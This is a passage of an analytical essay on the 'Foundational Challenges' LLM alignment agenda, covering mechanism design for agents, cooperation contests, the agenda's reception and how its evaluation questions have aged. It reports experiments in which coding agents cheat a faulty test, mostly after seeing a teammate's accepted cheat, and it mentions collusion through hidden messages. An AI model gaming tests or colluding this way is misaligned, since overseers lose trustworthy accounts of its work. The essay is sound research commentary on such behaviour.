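These rates do not show that listeners chose well. Suppose 45% of cars are good and the seller says it lies about 80% of the bad ones. A buyer who believes this should give a recommended car a 51% chance of being good. If the seller lies about every bad car, the chance is still 45%. Without a binding commitment, the seller gains by exaggerating its honesty, so the exchange is no longer incentive-compatible.

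### Whether the theory fits LLM-agents

Zhang and colleagues assume that AI agents are self-interested and try to maximise the objectives they acquired in training, an assumption that Anwar and colleagues question. In their discussion of mechanism design, Zhang and colleagues concede that the usual assumptions of rationality and utility maximisation may not fully apply to AI agents, but they offer no solution. Anwar and colleagues worry about human biases, which they expect LLM-agents to share, while Zhang and colleagues worry that AI agents may behave in ways fundamentally unlike human rationality.

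How much this matters depends on the rules. With the median, if one agent reports at random, the others still do best by reporting honestly, though the random report can change the result. The cake rule is more fragile, because an agent that cuts carelessly will not produce an equal split.

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, give a fuller answer. On one of the views they describe, an AI's "preferences" are shorthand for coherent behaviour. If its choices are consistent enough, a theorist can treat it as if it were maximising something. They point out that an auctioneer can raise money without understanding how bidders' brains work, and they expect commercial pressure to make AI systems more coherent. This answers the point about explicit objectives well, but it is weaker on biases, because a biased agent's choices may not be coherent.

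Agents can also change after the designer has fixed the rules. The United Nations University warns that a learning system may do well in testing and then adopt unforeseen strategies once deployed.

### Tests of cooperation

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest that bears directly on question 55 because it was modelled on Melting Pot. The paper's main authors include Lewis Hammond and Jose Hernandez-Orallo, two of Zhang's co-authors on the agenda. It lists Zhang among the contest participants with notable contributions.

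Twenty-five teams wrote code to guide the same small model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters. Their agents took part in text-based scenarios where interests partly conflicted, such as merchants haggling over prices or workers deciding whether to strike. The final round used 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen. Copies of one team's agent were in the majority in some of these, while in others a single copy dealt with unfamiliar partners.

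The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better. Only five did significantly better than a baseline "rational agent". Agents lost 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

This is weak evidence about today's agents, because Gemma 2 is far behind current models and sometimes failed to produce relevant text. Several teams reported much better scores in the practice scenarios, so they may have fitted their agents too closely to those scenarios. The scores measure cooperation rather than safety, and an agent that cooperates well may also be good at colluding.

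### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides more recent evidence of a group failure that tests of single agents would mostly miss. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Agents were instructed not to cheat by writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

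In most of the team experiments, agents could see a record of their teammates' code, with a label to show whether the system had accepted it. The results for gpt-5.6-luna, from several experiments, include:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from teammates (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
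| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, so it rejected every correct solution and accepted the cheats. In mechanism design terms, these rules are not incentive-compatible for an agent that wants acceptance. The problem did not require other agents. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepted code that passed, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such message. This complicates Bergemann and colleagues' answer, because a single sentence can change what an agent appears to want.

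Incentives do not explain everything, however. Claude Opus 5.5 worked under the same rules and saw the same kind of accepted cheat, but reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain this, which would make the result relevant to question 54. The ranking of models may not hold elsewhere. In an experiment by Hu and colleagues, which Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

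Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours and no work was labelled "accepted". On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

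The habit of cheating could also carry over to new work. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

Warnings helped most when they came early. After an honest agent pointed out the faulty test in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat they saw had no label, but 82% cheated if the system had already accepted it. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests. This would bring the incentives closer to what the designer wants, but the experiments did not test it. All of them used programming problems with a single faulty test.

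## How the agenda was received and used

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* accepted *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* on 2 September 2024, less than five months after the preprint appeared. The journal asks its reviewers whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. It does not ask them to judge importance, so acceptance is little evidence that the paper chose the right 18 challenges.

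The journal TMLR announced two certifications for the agenda on 3 September 2024. The Survey Certification recognizes unusually thorough or insightful surveys, although Anwar and colleagues say they do not attempt a comprehensive survey of any area. The Expert Certification is less of a compliment, because the journal gives it to accepted papers that have one of its designated expert reviewers among the authors.

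The authors had also shown the draft to outsiders. They thank Dan Hendrycks, the first author of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, and Sara Hooker, whose term "hardware lottery" they borrow in the section on values. They also thank Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, which the agenda criticises at length.

### The response from alignment researchers

On 6 June 2024, Krueger and Anwar introduced the agenda on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. They did not write on behalf of their co-authors. Krueger says that Anwar conceived and led the project and did much of the research, writing and editing, which confirms what the acknowledgements suggested. They had in mind a typical reader who was a first-year doctoral student new to the field.

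They complain that junior safety researchers cluster around a few problems, such as interpretability and jailbreaking. Since nobody knows which research will prove useful, they would like people to work on a wider range of problems. They are particularly sceptical of interpretability. They argue that if models do not share human concepts, even the best imaginable tools might not make the models interpretable.

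The agenda contains a partial counterexample. Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a game-playing AI system, and taught them to expert players. The experts could understand these concepts even though they do not appear in human games, but struggled to learn the ones that conflicted strongly with normal play. So people can sometimes understand unfamiliar concepts. However, chess is a narrow case, and Anwar and colleagues think the method is highly specific to AlphaZero.

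The post drew two comments, both about the phrase "safety/performance trade-offs". Krueger and Anwar consider these trade-offs central to the danger from advanced AI. For example, a system that only answers questions may be safer than one that pursues goals, but it will probably lose out because it is less capable.

One commenter preferred the phrase to the more common "alignment tax", but worried that both could mislead people into thinking that developers already know how to make a system safe and only have to accept the drawbacks. They would rather call it a trade-off between performance and a lower bound on risk.

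Suppose a regulator will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident, but every model useful enough to sell has at least a 1 in 100 chance. Developers could then give up performance until a model was barely worth selling and still not meet the regulator's limit. The objection seems right, and it fits the post's statement that nobody can provide high levels of assurance for the most advanced systems. Krueger, who apparently wrote the reply, defends the phrase for now and recalls using a paperweight as an example of an "AI system" that maximises safety. But this example rather supports the commenter's objection, since the only system known to be safe may be one that does nothing.

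The Nonlinear Library released an audio version of the forum post about the agenda, read aloud by software. Anwar also presented the agenda's 18 challenges in an online BuzzRobot talk, *What makes LLM alignment and safety challenging?*, which 38 people attended.

### Citations and uses

Some later papers probably cite the agenda only as background. Two 2025 papers on making models safer, *ARMOR* and *Advancing LLM Safe Alignment with Safety Representation Ranking*, list it in their references. The second cites it on its first two pages, where authors usually explain why a problem matters. *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs* (2025), which compares the value priorities of 75 models, also lists it. Its subject is close to the agenda's questions about testing values, but the reference does not show that those questions prompted the study.

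A more prominent citation is in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), an expert assessment written for governments. The agenda is reference 58, between a paper on forecasting with LLMs and one on LLMs as models of agents. The references seem to be in order of first citation, so the report probably first cites the agenda where it describes what AI systems can do. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, was an adviser on the agenda, so this is not quite an outside endorsement either.

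The later work with the clearest overlap is on multi-agent safety. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe three ways in which groups of agents can fail. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that should compete may collude. They also list seven factors that make such failures more likely. Many of their topics match questions in the agenda:

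| Subject in the agenda | Closest topic in the 2025 report |
|---|---|
| Dispositions that models pick up from text (question 54) | Undesirable dispositions from human data |
| Agents that share a model and fail together (57) | Homogeneity and correlated failures |
| Abilities that only groups have (58) | Emergent capabilities |
| Collusion (59–61) | Collusion in markets and through hidden messages |
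| Remedies from multi-agent reinforcement learning (62) | Agents that learn to give each other incentives |

Hammond and colleagues also cover problems that have no heading in the agenda, such as extortion, feedback loops between agents and attacks by swarms of agents. In one of their experiments, two models trained on US and Indian driving rules failed to clear a path for emergency vehicles in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

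Despite the overlap with the agenda, Hammond and his coauthors do not present their report as an answer to its questions. They want to explain how failures come about, rather than just list open problems. They cite the agenda as an example of research on single AI systems, though they must have known about its multi-agent challenge, since Hammond and five of the others also worked on the agenda. Their description is fair for most of the 18 challenges, but it leaves out the agenda's nine questions about groups of agents.

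By 2026, the multi-agent challenge's main point had become standard in the field. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) treats multi-agent risks as a separate category, on the grounds that evaluations of single agents cannot predict them. It credits Hammond and colleagues for the risk factors. If the agenda influenced this line of research, it may have done so mostly through its contributors. It is also unclear whether the agenda influenced the Concordia contest, because the contest was modeled on Melting Pot, which is older than the agenda.

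None of these responses discusses Zhang's contribution. Krueger and Anwar recommend two subjects close to Zhang's research but do not name Zhang. They say that safety researchers have paid too little attention to the "lotteries" that influence which values developers choose. They also suggest that older work on single-agent and multi-agent reinforcement learning could offer easy gains for research on LLM agents.

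Zhang is the agenda's twelfth author, so bibliographies that shorten the author list may leave Zhang out. *ARMOR* and *Advancing LLM Safe Alignment with Safety Representation Ranking* both list only the first ten authors, though the second paper names Zhang in its entry for *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* prints a longer list that includes Zhang.

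### What the agenda leaves out

Anwar and colleagues concede that their list is incomplete. They concentrated on problems that are imminent and relatively undisputed, and left out more speculative ones. This makes sense for doctoral students, who need problems they can study now. But it also means the agenda has no questions about risks that are disputed but very serious, where early research might be most valuable. Krueger and Anwar warned the Alignment Forum's readers that the agenda does not focus on existential safety, the prevention of catastrophes that could threaten humanity's survival. They added that existential safety has a considerable and growing overlap with mainstream LLM safety.

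The agenda also covers only systems based on LLMs, so it excludes, for example, recommender systems and generative models for biology. Its authors deliberately left out some whole fields, including systems whose safety can be proved and cooperative AI, the study of how AI can help people and machines cooperate. Leaving out cooperative AI is a little strange because questions 55 and 56 are about measuring and encouraging cooperation between agents. The omission may also help explain why Hammond and colleagues, whose report comes from the Cooperative AI Foundation, class the agenda with work on single systems.

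Another limitation is the agenda's emphasis on technical problems. Krueger and Anwar criticise safety researchers for fixating on the technical side, but the authors classify most of the agenda's own challenges as fully technical. The authors admit that giving sociotechnical challenges their own section makes them look too separate from the rest. They say they favoured social problems that research could help to solve, which leaves less room for those that mainly need political decisions.

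Anwar and colleagues count the challenge on evaluations as fully technical, but some of the faults it describes have social causes. For instance, researchers test models mostly in English, and one study found that GPT-4 behaved unsafely more often in languages with little training data. Another found that crowdworkers, whom researchers hire to provide human judgements, often used LLMs to do the work. Anwar and colleagues suggest better incentives for the workers and refer readers to the section on governance on this point.

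"Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models" acknowledges that its governance discussion leans towards the United States, Europe and China. The author list has a similar tilt, and Zhang's institution, Peking University, is the only one on it outside Europe and North America.

### How the evaluation challenge has aged

Anwar and colleagues expected some challenges to disappear as models improved, others to change form and new ones to emerge. Evaluation (questions 85 to 97) is a good test of this prediction. It is also one of the parts Krueger and Anwar recommended most strongly, because many AI governance proposals depend on evaluations and they thought policymakers were far too optimistic about them.

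One problem is that a model's score depends on how the tester sets up the task. In an experiment cited in the agenda, GPT-4's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 53.9% to 84.3% with special prompting and the ability to run code. A safety rule for models that scored over 80% would have applied to GPT-4 under the second setup but not the first. The example is now out of date, since leading models solve such problems without special prompts.

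Wording still matters in other tests, however. Gemma 3 answered political questions inconsistently when they were reworded, so Question 86, on how to allow for this sensitivity, is still open for tests of opinions. The result is weaker evidence about tests of ability, because a good model can reach the right answer to a maths problem from almost any wording, while a political question may not have a right answer. Gemma 3 is also a fairly small model.

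A model's high score can also mislead if its training data included the test questions. Roberts and colleagues, cited in the agenda, found that GPT-4 was more likely to solve programming and maths problems that were popular online, but only if the problems were released before its training cutoff. If popular problems were just easier, the pattern should have continued with newer ones, so memorisation is the better explanation. Developers cannot easily prevent this because test questions spread across the internet. In another study, blocking the original sources of MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, removed only 1.5% of the contamination.

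Question 90 is about finding faults that developers have trained a model to hide. ChatGPT, for example, seemed free of stereotypes in simple tests but expressed them when researchers gave it a persona. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues found in their 2026 study of value conflicts that more recent models also behave differently in different roles. Testing a model in several roles, as the agenda suggests, is still sensible, but testers need to distinguish hidden faults from role-playing.

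The agenda's warnings about LLM judges (question 91) apply to some of Zhang's own research. Anwar and colleagues cite evidence that these judges are biased toward longer answers and their own writing, and that answer order affects their choices. *ValueDCG*, *Amulet* and *PoliCon* all use models to score other models. The evidence above includes a comparison with human ratings only for *PoliCon*. The agenda calls for this kind of check, and in *PoliCon* it showed errors large enough to matter in close votes.

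In Vaid's 2026 experiments, agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. None of questions 85 to 97 addresses this further problem. Testing each agent separately would not have exposed it, even with a better prompt or an uncontaminated test. Anwar and colleagues had anticipated this kind of failure, but in the multi-agent challenge. They wrote each challenge to be read on its own, so someone who read only the one on evaluations could easily miss it.
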